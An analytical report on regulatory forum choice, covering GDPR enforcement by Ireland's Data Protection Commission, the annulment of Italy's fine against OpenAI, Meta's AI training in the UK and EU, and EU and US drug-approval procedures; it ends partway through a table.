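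There is strong evidence that the one-stop shop is slow. In September 2018 Meta notified the DPC of data breaches involving user tokens, the digital keys that keep people logged in. *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that the DPC did not decide the cases until December 2024, when it fined Meta €251 million. Italy issued a fine less than 20 months after a data breach at ChatGPT, but it acted alone and did not have to circulate a draft decision.

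At the end of 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 87 inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. It issued ten final decisions that year, and at that pace it would need almost nine years to clear the backlog. It also issued 92 provisional decisions, so the pace may soon increase. Limited resources could explain some of the delay, since the DPC had 295 staff and a budget of €29 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

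A lack of resources does not explain why the DPC went to court to avoid an investigation. The Board had told the DPC to look further into a complaint about Meta made on the GDPR's first day, in May 2018. The DPC challenged the order before the EU's General Court and lost in January 2025.

The best evidence on leniency comes from disputes that reached the Board under Article 65. The DPC proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about what it did with their data. Other authorities objected, the Board backed them, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 the DPC wanted Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but did not propose a fine. The Board insisted on one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion, still the largest fine under the GDPR. In these two cases, other authorities added almost €1.4 billion, about a third of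 the €4.04 billion in fines that the DPC has issued since May 2018. Arnal concludes that most of Ireland's large fines resulted from the Board's decisions.

The Board adopted no binding decisions under Article 65 or 66 in 2024 or 2025, although the number of one-stop-shop procedures rose from 982 to 1,299, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board regards the lack of binding decisions as a sign of growing consensus. The largest recent case suggests that other authorities have not simply given up objecting. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China, and the other authorities agreed without a dispute. The DPC may now propose heavier fines because it expects the Board to impose them anyway, in which case Article 65 limits forum shopping even in years when nobody uses it.

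Ireland's large share of GDPR fines is limited evidence that its regulator, the DPC, is strict. The DPC was responsible for 87 percent of the EU total in 2023, according to its own figures. Its fines come to €4.04 billion, more than half of the €7.1 billion that PPC Land reports for all European regulators since 2018. But the GDPR ties the maximum fine to a company's worldwide turnover, and Ireland supervises several of the world's largest companies, so even a fairly lenient regulator in its position would impose large fines. A better test would compare the fines different authorities impose for similar breaches, as a share of turnover.

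The privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, argues the opposite, calculating that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has collected only 0.6 percent of its fines against large technology companies. This is mostly due to litigation, because the DPC has to ask a court to confirm each fine and the companies have appealed against the biggest. The disputed fines against Meta (€1.2 billion), TikTok (€530 million) and LinkedIn (€310 million) make up half the total value of the fines the DPC has imposed.

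The courts can delay changes to a service as well. The DPC had ordered TikTok to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend them. TikTok argued that compliance would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the Irish High Court put the order on hold until it could hear TikTok's appeal, on condition that the company tell users more about the transfers. The DPC has appealed that ruling to the Supreme Court.

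Fines from other countries can be overturned too. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely upheld the regulator's findings of a breach (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026).

### Why the companies are in Ireland

Google opened its Dublin office in 2003, and Facebook chose the city for its international headquarters in 2008, a decade before the GDPR applied, so neither can have been responding to the one-stop shop. Even PPC Land, which is very critical of the DPC, attributes the headquarters to Ireland's corporate tax rules. English-speaking staff and the right to recruit from across the EU were also attractions. Under the one-stop shop, these companies' earlier decisions about tax and labour then determined their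 regulator.

Companies that arrived after 2018 knew who their regulator would be, so leniency could have influenced them. But they also had the older reasons for choosing Ireland, and neither PPC Land nor Arnal tries to separate the effects. A researcher could do so by checking whether companies that depend most on personal data became more likely than others to pick Ireland after 2018.

Critics also point to the DPC's personal ties to the industry. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years in policy jobs at Meta, became one of the DPC's three commissioners. noyb described this as a "big tech lobbyist" policing big tech. The appointment may make the DPC more attractive to companies, but it is too recent to explain where they based themselves or how the DPC treated them in its first seven years under the GDPR.

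The DPC is also easy to talk to, which is a less obvious attraction for companies. It had 498 supervisory contacts with multinational technology businesses in 2025. Technology companies initiated 43 percent of the 352 contacts that directly involved them. A company that can discuss a product with its regulator before launch is less likely to face a sudden ban, whether or not the regulator is lenient.

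### OpenAI and the Court of Rome

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's Garante read about it in the press and on 30 March temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of the month. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check.

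Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states began their own investigations that spring. OpenAI had incorporated OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, so the ban cannot have prompted that step. It opened a Dublin office in September, then told European users that the Irish company would become the controller of their data, meaning the company legally responsible for it, from 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted this as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. The DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment on the day the change took effect.

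The Garante had notified OpenAI of formal charges three weeks earlier, on 26 January. It continued with the case and, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started;
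- told people too little about how it used their data;
- launched without a way to check users' ages;
- not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante considered all these breaches complete before February 2024 and therefore within its own power to punish. It sent the Irish regulator its files on breaches that it thought were continuing.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, and annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). It did not examine the other nine grounds, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

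The GDPR has no explicit rule for when a company sets up its first EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court therefore relied on the Board's Opinion 8/2019, which it treated as authoritative though not binding. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the authority in the country of the new establishment, and jurisdiction is not fixed until there is a final decision. The court held that the Garante had been entitled to bring charges in January 2024 but should have handed the case to Ireland as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI's establishment in February.

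The Garante argued that the opinion applies only to continuing breaches, citing a passage that describes the issue as "mainly" concerning them. The court took "mainly" to imply that completed breaches can raise the issue too. It also objected that a court must settle jurisdiction before considering the merits, but under the Garante's rule it would have to examine the merits first to tell whether a breach was complete or continuing. The rule could also leave two authorities with parts of the same case, as had happened here.

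The Garante also argued that the rules in force when OpenAI committed the breaches should decide who could punish them. The court replied that the rules were still the same and only the facts had changed, because OpenAI had acquired an establishment. It noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland, and it found that no exception for local or urgent cases applied.

The court did not mention one piece of evidence that favours the Garante. In its May 2024 report, the Board's own ChatGPT task force wrote that cases about breaches of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the new lead authority. The task force might not have specified continuing breaches if it had thought every pending case should move.

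*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) raises a more serious objection. The court explained why Italy lost jurisdiction, but not how Ireland could have gained it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, which is the source of a lead authority's power. For example, OpenAI had 72 hours to report the March 2023 data breach, and that period ended before OpenAI Ireland was a registered company. If Ireland cannot punish the failure to report the breach, no authority can, because Italy has lost jurisdiction.

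Christakis and Monga illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities have been investigating. If DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, then on the court's reasoning that fine and all the other pending cases would be invalid. Any foreign developer could launch without a European office, put up with temporary bans, and then set up in a country it likes before any authority reaches a final decision.

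ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) is more favourable to the ruling. The law firm argues that the case "merely changes hands" and that the DPC will presumably take up the allegations in cooperation with the other authorities. A clear cut-off date also makes it possible to tell which authority is in charge without first agreeing on what kind of breach occurred. But even this firm advises AI companies to treat their choice of country, and how quickly they obtain recognition there, as a "strategic lever".

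The court's cut-off date is defensible, since the Board wanted to avoid both two lead authorities and none. Whether the ruling achieves that depends on whether Ireland can punish what OpenAI did before February 2024, which the court left open. So far there is little sign that it will. By March 2026 no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows that the DPC closed a Dutch complaint against OpenAI Ireland in May 2025 through a settlement. The complaint then counted as withdrawn, and such a settlement sets no precedent on how OpenAI trained its models.

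The judgment's limits make the tactic less powerful than the DeepSeek example suggests. A single judge of a first-instance court wrote it, and authorities in other countries do not have to follow it. A final decision issued before the company has its establishment would still stand. National authorities also keep their urgent powers, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT because of the temporary ban of 2023, not the fine. The tactic can only help a company escape punishment for its launch, a benefit that matters most to a developer that releases first and deals with compliance later.

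In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal in its timeline of the case. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to answer the question, and its answer would bind every member state.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI chose Ireland because of its regulator. The €15 million was small for the company, which gained more by replacing investigations in at least five countries with a single lead authority. An establishment in Spain or France would have achieved that too.

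### Meta's AI training in Britain and the EU

Meta already had a lead authority in the EU when it decided to train AI models on its users' posts. Britain kept nearly the same data protection law after it left the EU, but only one authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies it there. Meta's plan therefore provided something close to a natural experiment on how much it matters that the EU has many authorities.

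In May 2024 Meta told users that it would train its Llama models on their Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but not on private chats. It let users opt out, but relied on legitimate interest rather than consent. This legal basis allows a company to use personal data if it has a lawful reason that people's rights do not outweigh. On 6 June noyb complained to eleven national authorities and asked them to use their urgent powers before the change was due to take effect on 26 June. Meta paused the plan across the EU on 14 June at the DPC's request, and also paused it in Britain.

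The British pause lasted about three months. Meta made it easier for people to object, gave them longer to do so, and announced on 13 September that it would go ahead. The ICO praised the changes but did not formally approve the training.

In the EU, the DPC asked the Board for an opinion, which a lead authority does not have to do. Arnal links this caution to the earlier cases in which other authorities had challenged the DPC's decisions. The Board adopted its Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, six months after the pause began. It dealt with three questions that matter to every developer whose training data includes personal information:

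- **Is the model itself personal data?** A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify people in the training data or extract their data with prompts. The answer may differ between a public model and one that only a company's employees can use.
- **Can a developer rely on legitimate interest?** It can, if it has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. The last step depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect such a use of their data.
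- **What if the training was unlawful?** Using the model afterwards may be unlawful too, unless the model is genuinely anonymous.

The Board left the assessment of each model to the national authorities, so two authorities could apply the same tests to the same model and still disagree, at least where the developer has no lead authority.

Meta resumed its plan in May 2025. It had improved its notices and objection form, and it now removed identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output. That month, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop the training.

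Meta could therefore train on Europeans' posts only about eight months later than on British ones. Arnal blames the delay on the way the EU applies the GDPR, not on the law itself, and the comparison supports that. But the outcomes differed less than Arnal suggests. Arnal writes in the abstract that the UK "swiftly determined" that Meta could train its model, but acknowledges in the text that the ICO gave no approval. In both the UK and the EU, Meta ended up relying on legitimate interest with an opt-out. Some of the extra time in the EU went into producing an opinion that now applies to every developer.

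Meta waited longer under the DPC than under the ICO in this case, which fits poorly with the theory that companies benefit from a lenient Irish regulator. The DPC seems to have been more cautious because the other authorities could overrule it, so Meta could not gain much from having it as lead regulator.

The DPC was tougher on X. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop the company from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. The DPC opened an inquiry into Grok's training in 2025 and another in February 2026 into the sexualised images that Grok had produced (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

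The DPC negotiated with LinkedIn. In March 2025 the company told the DPC that it planned to start training AI models on its European members' data in November. The DPC raised concerns, and LinkedIn agreed to use less data, from a shorter period, improve its notices, do more to exclude users under 18, and filter out sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC then said that it had not approved the training but saw no need to intervene further for the time being. It also required LinkedIn to report, within five months of starting the training, on how well the safeguards were working.

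These negotiations changed products before the harm occurred, which the €15 million Italian fine did not. But they leave other developers with less guidance, because a settlement produces no ruling on what the law requires. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that could provide some of that guidance through new provisions on legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. In February 2026 the Board broadly supported the idea but asked for improvements.

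### The new rules on procedure

The EU has also tried to speed up cross-border cases. In December 2025 it completed a regulation on GDPR enforcement procedure that will apply from 2027, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). The regulation sets common rules for cross-border cases and for disputes that go to the Board. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases and a shorter procedure for simple ones. Companies and complainants will have more uniform rights to be heard, and the lead authority will have to consult the others earlier on the main issues.

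The DPC's inquiries into Meta's 2018 data breaches took about 75 months, but the new limits would have capped them at 27. If authorities keep to the deadlines, companies will gain less from having a slow regulator. However, PPC Land reported in April 2025, when the rules were still a draft, that they might create about ten types of procedure and delay enforcement further.

The regulation does not change which authority leads a case. Its new deadlines also do not cover authorities investigating a company with no EU establishment, as the Garante was when it began its case against OpenAI. A developer in that position could still open an office in another EU country before the authority decided and, if other courts follow the one in Rome, move the case to that country's regulator.

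## Did mutual recognition of medicines weaken drug review in Europe?

Drug companies in Europe have more freedom to choose a regulator than technology companies have under the GDPR. A company that wants to sell a medicine in several EU countries can often pick the national agency that writes the main assessment, and can pick a different one for its next product without moving an office. Agencies compete for this work because it brings in fees. In the 1990s some regulators feared this competition would make medicines less safe. Researchers have found no sign that it did, but neither side of the debate measured safety in a way that could have revealed a moderate decline.

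### Common rules without common decisions

Thalidomide was a sedative thought to be exceptionally safe. By 1961 it was clear that it caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The disaster exposed the lack of effective drug control in almost every European country (Feick, 2002, *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness*).

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, passed its first directive on medicines in 1965. It required every member state to assess a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy before letting a company sell it. The European Commission hoped that countries with the same rules would come to accept each other's decisions. But *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals* (Röttger-Wirtz, 2020) points out that the directive asked for clinical studies without specifying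 what they had to contain.

Two directives in 1975 went further. One set detailed requirements for trials, and the other created a voluntary procedure in which a company with approval in one country could ask at least five others to accept that approval. If a country objected, a committee of national experts gave a non-binding opinion. Companies made only 41 applications in eight years. In 1983 the Community reduced the minimum to two countries, but the countries asked to accept an approval still raised objections in every case.

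Feick (2005), in *Learning and interest accommodation in policy and institutional change*, attributes these refusals to the discretion agencies kept under the common rules. Two agencies can read the same trial and disagree about whether a modest benefit justifies a rare side effect. Medical traditions, health insurance rules and the interests of local manufacturers also differed between countries, and the agencies wanted to keep their independence.

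EU law did not force countries to give up their own drug reviews. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about the liqueur Cassis de Dijon that a product lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed in the others. The Commission hoped this ruling would also oblige countries to accept each other's drug approvals. According to *Towards a European FDA?* (Broscheid and Feick, 2005), the Court was unwilling to go that far in a field as complex as medicines, and the treaty let countries restrict trade to protect health.

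A third attempt, in 1987, worked better. For biotechnology and other advanced medicines, the expert committee discussed each application before any country decided. Its opinion was still not binding, but national agencies followed it more often than before. Röttger-Wirtz links this to the novelty of biotechnology, which left the agencies with few earlier decisions to defend.

The Community built on that experience in a 1993 reform, which took effect in 1995 and created a central procedure and a new agency, now called the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee of experts from the national agencies assesses the medicine, and the Commission then makes one decision for the whole EU. The committee chooses two of its own members to lead each assessment, so the company doesn't pick its reviewers. In the first five years the committee reached 107 of its 123 favourable opinions by consensus.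 The central procedure was at first compulsory for biotechnology products and optional for other innovative ones. The EU has since made it compulsory for many more products, including new substances for cancer, HIV and diabetes.

Mutual recognition continued for most other medicines that companies wanted to sell in more than one country. Feick attributes this combination of procedures to the interests of the companies and national agencies. Large research companies wanted one quick decision that covered the whole market. Smaller companies with older products often sold in only a few countries and preferred to deal with an agency they knew. The combination also let the national agencies keep most of their work.

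### The path of one application

Suppose a company already sells a blood pressure tablet in the Netherlands and wants to sell it in Germany, Sweden and Italy.

1. The Netherlands becomes the reference member state. Its agency updates its assessment report and sends it to the other three agencies with the approved product information, which tells doctors what the tablet treats, at what dose and with what risks.
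2. The other agencies have 90 days to accept the assessment. They may refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health".
3. If they cannot settle an objection among themselves, the case goes to a coordination group of the national agencies, the CMDh, which has 60 days to find a consensus.
4. If it fails, the EMA's scientific committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a decision that binds all the countries. This last stage is called arbitration.
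5. If the result is favourable, each country issues its own licence.

The company effectively chose its reference member state earlier, when it first applied in the Netherlands. That choice mattered less until the end of 1997, because a company could apply separately in several countries and let each agency decide for itself. From 1 January 1998, a company with a licence in one country had to use mutual recognition to get licences in others. A purely national licence remained possible only for a medicine sold in a single country.

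For years nobody agreed on what counted as a serious risk. Feick reports complaints that agencies used the serious-risk exception for minor objections. A 2006 Commission guideline defined a serious risk as a significant probability of a serious hazard, such as death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability or a birth defect.

A 2004 law added the decentralised procedure, for medicines that no EU country has approved yet. The company still picks the reference member state, but that country's agency circulates a draft assessment and the other agencies comment on it before any of them decides. Michal Bobek, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, compared this to cooking with friends instead of serving them a finished meal.

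National agencies agree more easily before any of them has licensed the medicine. Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, examined all 10,392 mutual recognition and decentralised procedures completed from 2006 to 2013. Unresolved objections went to the CMDh in 8.6 percent of mutual recognition procedures, in which one country has already licensed the medicine, but in only 1.8 percent of decentralised procedures, in which none has. One likely reason is that a country is reluctant to change the terms of a licence it has already granted.

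The decentralised procedure is now more common than mutual recognition. In 2019 agencies completed 996 decentralised procedures and 332 mutual recognition ones, according to CMDh statistics that Röttger-Wirtz cites. The central procedure is much smaller, with 84 applications in 2018. According to Malvik and Vokrouhlická's *CMDh report to PCWP/HCPWP* (2025), the EMA concentrates on innovative medicines, while the national agencies mainly handle generics, which are copies of medicines that have lost their legal protection.

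### Which agencies companies picked

A few agencies handle much of the review work. In 2019, Germany's main drug agency acted for the reference member state in 286 decentralised procedures, equivalent to about 29 percent of the 996 that all agencies completed that year, although the German figure may also include unfinished cases. An equal split among some thirty countries would have given each about 33.

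Ebbers and colleagues found that five countries had acted as reference member state in more than three-quarters of the disputed procedures. They did not publish each country's share of all procedures.

| Reference member state | Cases referred to the CMDh | Ended in refusal or withdrawal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 | 5% |
| Germany | 68 | 9 | 13% |
| Denmark | 54 | 29 | 54% |
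| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 86 | 22 | 26% |

More than half of the disputed medicines that Denmark had assessed failed, which could be a sign of leniency or could reflect the kinds of medicine that companies brought there. Without the total number of procedures Denmark led, we cannot tell whether 29 failures in eight years were many or few. Assessments by the Dutch and Swedish agencies, which companies often chose, usually survived a challenge. Other countries disputed 118 medicines that these two had assessed, and all but four still got a licence.

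Companies chose between agencies partly on speed, because each month of delay meant lost sales. Feick reports that the British agency had long been fast and advertised its speed. The German agency was slow and put more resources into European procedures than into purely national ones, which took about 70 percent longer. Smaller companies also valued an agency they already knew, often the one in their home country.

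An agency that is merely fast may not help the company much, because other countries can object to its work. French reviews had once been extremely quick but slowed between 1990 and 1995. Feick cites the interpretation that the French agency was trying to gain credibility before the new procedures began. He also notes that a country passed over as reference member state may be tempted to show that its rival worked quickly but not well enough. The risk of such objections gives companies a reason to choose an agency with a good scientific reputation, though no one has measured how much weight they give to reputation, speed or fees.

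Agencies still advertise for work as reference member states. In March 2026 the Austrian agency, BASG, announced in *Current issue of “RMS NEWS”* (2026) that Austria ranked tenth among reference member states for approval procedures completed in 2025 and ninth for procedures started, according to the CMDh's annual statistics. The agency thanked companies for their trust and linked to a flyer about its services and a timetable of free slots.

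### Withdrawals and arbitration

In the early years, companies avoided nearly all arbitration by withdrawing from any country that objected. They started 1,676 mutual recognition procedures between 1995 and 2001, and the agencies held 284 special meetings to resolve disagreements, but only ten cases went to arbitration. In 2000, companies withdrew from at least one country in more than 30 percent of procedures. Feick explains that giving up one market, perhaps a small one, usually made more commercial sense than arbitration, which took time and could end in an unfavourable result covering every country where the company had applied.

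A company could withdraw its application from a country whose agency thought the medicine might be dangerous, and still keep its licence in the reference member state and in every country that had accepted that state's assessment. A lenient reference member state could therefore help a company enter part of the European market, but not all of it.

Many of the objections had little to do with danger. The national agencies studied the withdrawals in procedures completed between April and September 2000 and found that more than half arose from disagreements over the product information. Generics accounted for almost half of the withdrawals, while new active substances caused far fewer problems. France also accounted for almost half. The French agency insisted that a generic carry the same information as the original, apparently in part because French pharmacists could substitute one for the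 other.

Under the 2004 law, according to Röttger-Wirtz, a company can no longer avoid arbitration by withdrawing from the country that objects. Feick had written in 2002 that the EU was unlikely to make arbitration compulsory. The law also replaced the agencies' informal group with the CMDh, which began work in November 2005, according to CMDh's *RECENTLY PUBLISHED* (2025).

Companies still withdraw from individual countries, but mostly in procedures that never reach a formal dispute. A survey by Ebbers and colleagues found such withdrawals in 20 of 208 procedures, usually for reasons other than safety. The survey is weak evidence because only 16 of 58 companies replied and the generics industry association declined to take part, although generics made up 78 percent of all procedures.

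Formal disputes have become rare. Agencies referred 14.5 percent of procedures to the CMDh in 2006 but only 1.6 percent in 2013. Of the 377 referrals over those eight years, the CMDh settled 272 by consensus, and the other 105 went to arbitration. Seventy ended in refusal or withdrawal, which is less than 1 percent of all procedures.

Only part of the drop came from the shift to the decentralised procedure. The 2006 rate was well above the eight-year average for either procedure, so disputes must also have become less common within at least one of them. Ebbers and colleagues think agencies and companies learned from experience. Agencies had clearer guidance on what counts as a serious risk, and companies submitted better applications.

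They also suggest, less reassuringly, that companies may have learned which countries to avoid. Companies may also withdraw a weak application from every country before it becomes a formal dispute. In the survey, 11 percent of procedures failed before any referral. A low dispute rate could therefore mean that agencies agree more, that companies choose more carefully where to apply, or both.

When agencies objected to the design of a trial, or doubted that a generic was equivalent to the original, about a third of the medicines failed. None failed in the 19 referrals classified mainly as safety concerns. Those concerns may have been exaggerated, or the agencies may have addressed them by restricting who could take the medicine, which Ebbers and colleagues did not count as a failure.

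### Did patients become less safe?

The main argument that the system endangers public health comes from Abraham and Lewis's *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation* (1999). They conducted 42 interviews with regulators, industry scientists and company staff in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. At least half of the regulators were concerned that common safety standards and competition for fees threatened public health. They felt pressure to "sell themselves" as the fastest reviewers. The Swedish regulators were the most worried, while most people from industry expected no harm.

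Abraham and Lewis also argue that industry had captured the regulators, so that agencies had come to serve the companies they were supposed to control. Their later work, as summarised by Feick, describes close and informal relations between agencies and companies, protected by secrecy. Feick also quotes the EMA's first director as saying that the pharmaceutical sector had "traditionally been overregulated". The remark shows that the director sympathised with the industry, but not that the agency approved a dangerous medicine.

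The interviews are good evidence that regulators felt pressure, because the interviewees knew the work and some were criticising a system that funded their own agencies. But regulators may worry about falling standards without having seen them fall. When Abraham and Lewis wrote, companies had been obliged to use mutual recognition for only about a year. They acknowledge that secrecy made it impossible to verify either the regulators' fears or the industry's optimism.

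The regulators were also less united than this result suggests. Consultants who surveyed them for the Commission in 2000 found that 12 of 15 authorities were satisfied with mutual recognition. Both findings can be true because an agency may officially approve of a procedure that preserves its independence while some of its staff have doubts about safety. As Feick notes, Abraham and Lewis themselves found that agencies in the European procedures seemed to apply standards more strictly because they checked one another's work.

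Feick reaches a more favourable conclusion. He finds little evidence that patients were less well protected, partly because Europe had seen no drug disaster comparable to thalidomide. Approval times at most national agencies had been converging before 1995, and he considers competition between the agencies one of the causes. The median time settled at about 1.2 years under the central procedure, and mutual recognition took four to five months longer.

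The figures on approval times are reliable, but they do not show whether faster reviews were also less thorough. An agency can save time by hiring more staff and keeping to deadlines, or by checking less. In Aka's model of competing agencies, fees can raise or lower the quality of review. Feick calls the question of how public health was affected "practically unanswerable" with any precision, because nobody systematically tracked what happened to patients after the agencies approved a medicine.

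The absence of a second thalidomide between 1995 and 2002 is very weak evidence that mutual recognition left drug review as strict as before. If such disasters happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in those seven years would be about 70 percent. If lax review had doubled their frequency, the chance would still have been about 50 percent.

A better study would compare how often medicines later needed a serious safety warning or a recall, depending on which country had assessed them. But even that might miss a real decline in the quality of review. Only 600 of the procedures that Ebbers and colleagues examined involved a full set of new data. Suppose strict agencies had assessed half of those medicines and lenient agencies the other half, and 4 percent of the first group later had serious safety problems. The rate in the second group would have to be almost 10 percent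 for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A rise from 4 to 6 percent would harm many patients, but an equal chance of detecting it would require nearly 1,900 medicines in each group.

Technopolis Group's *Study in support of the evaluation and impact assessment* (2023) covers the longer period from 2005 to 2020. The companies, authorities, doctors and patient groups consulted for the study said that protecting public health was the most successful part of EU medicines law. This evidence is more recent than that from the 1990s, but it again consists of opinions, and they concern the law as a whole rather than the choice of agency.

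There are better reasons to doubt that mutual recognition did great damage. The other countries could refuse the assessment, which limited what a company gained from a lenient agency. Companies didn't see the procedure as an easy route to approval. In the 2000 survey, 29 of 52 were dissatisfied with mutual recognition, and 3 of 32 with the central procedure. One of their main complaints was that countries did not accept each other's decisions.

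The riskiest medicines were also mostly outside the mutual recognition system. A generic contains an active substance that doctors have already used for years, so a careless review is less likely to miss an unknown danger. Many of the new substances went through the central procedure, in which companies could not choose the lead assessors. Europe's experience is therefore much stronger evidence about letting companies choose who reviews familiar products than about letting them choose who reviews products whose dangers nobody yet understands.

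### What AI models lack

A frontier AI model is more like a new drug than a generic one, and it lacks several features that helped drug agencies rely on each other's work.

A medicine's licence specifies its composition, strength and uses, and these stay the same after approval unless the company reports a change. Minor changes require a notification, while riskier ones may need new data and prior approval. A new strength or a new way of taking the medicine goes through the same procedure as the original application. The reference member state also leads the review of these changes, which keeps all the licences aligned. An AI model has no such fixed form, so one country's approval of the version it tested could be out of date before a second country decided whether to accept it.

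Drug agencies also have standard trials. EU law has set detailed requirements for these trials since 1975, and most generics are tested for equivalence to a known product. Agencies still disagreed about equivalence in dozens of the disputes between 2006 and 2013. AI evaluators usually lack both an agreed method and an agreed threshold for failure.

The agencies in a mutual recognition procedure all receive the same assessment report and can ask the company about the evidence behind it. When they disagree, it is usually because they judge the evidence differently rather than because they lack access to it. Even with a shared dossier, some European agencies repeated part of the reference member state's assessment before accepting it. AI developers can choose which institutes test a model before release, so an AI safety institute may have only a foreign institute's published report, and it could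 not repeat part of the assessment from that alone.

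## How often do independent drug regulators agree, and what makes them agree?

National agencies in the EU must normally accept each other's assessments of a medicine, but the EU and the United States have no such duty to each other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EMA each review a new drug under their own law, and neither can overrule the other. They reach the same decision on more than 90 percent of finished applications, but on about 64 percent of cases where they have to judge early evidence.

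### Finished applications

Officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compared 107 applications for new drugs that both agencies had handled between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' first decisions matched in 91 percent of cases (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*). Most of the disagreements disappeared when companies applied again or asked for a re-examination, and the agencies ended up differing on only two drugs, or 2 percent of the total (Brennan, 2019, *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*). The EMA approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, but the FDA approved neither.

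Some of the early disagreements came from procedure. The EMA can pause a review while a company supplies more data. For most of the drugs that the FDA approved at the second attempt, it relied on the same extra data that the EMA had received during its first review. Both agencies needed the same evidence in those cases, but only the FDA recorded a refusal before receiving it.

High concordance is also less impressive when agencies rarely refuse anything. If two agencies each approved 95 percent of applications and picked their refusals at random, they would still agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The first-round figure of 91 percent is close to that level, though the final figure of 98 percent is well above it.

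Lau and Seifert cover a longer period, from 2013 to 2023, but they count approvals instead of comparing decisions on shared applications. In their count, 347 new drugs had approval from both agencies, 185 from the FDA alone, and 42 from the EMA alone. The overlap is 60 percent, but this is a poor measure of how often the agencies disagreed. Some of the 185 went through national procedures in Europe, which the count leaves out, and others were still under review there. Nine of the EMA's 42 were for COVID-19, and the FDA had authorised many COVID-19 products under emergency powers that do not count as full approvals.

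Lau and Seifert selected nine drugs that either the FDA or the EMA approved and the other turned down. Neither agency was always more lenient. For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the EMA approved ataluren and the FDA approved eteplirsen, and each rejected the other's choice for much the same reason, a lack of evidence that the drug worked. But the FDA turned down bulevirtide, a hepatitis treatment, because of concerns about manufacturing and delivery, and asked for no new data on safety or efficacy.

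### Early evidence

Both agencies run programmes that give extra advice, and often a faster review, to promising drugs for serious diseases. The FDA's breakthrough therapy programme requires early clinical evidence of a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The EMA's equivalent is PRIME. Companies apply to these programmes while still developing the drug, often after only small trials.

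*Considering Global Development?* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) examined requests that companies had made to both agencies by the end of 2020, including requests to a second FDA programme, for regenerative medicines such as cell therapies. Of 176 shared requests, both agencies granted 55, both refused 57, and they split on 64, so they agreed 63.6 percent of the time, counting withdrawn requests as refusals. On average the agencies granted about half of the requests, so if they had decided at random they would have agreed about 50 percent of the time.

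Hanaizi and colleagues work for the two agencies and could read both agencies' internal files. They looked for the causes of disagreement in a narrower set of 151 requests, which excludes the regenerative programme. The agencies disagreed on 58 of them.

| Main reason for the split | Products |
|---|---|
| The company submitted different data | 7 |
| The programmes had different rules | 13 |
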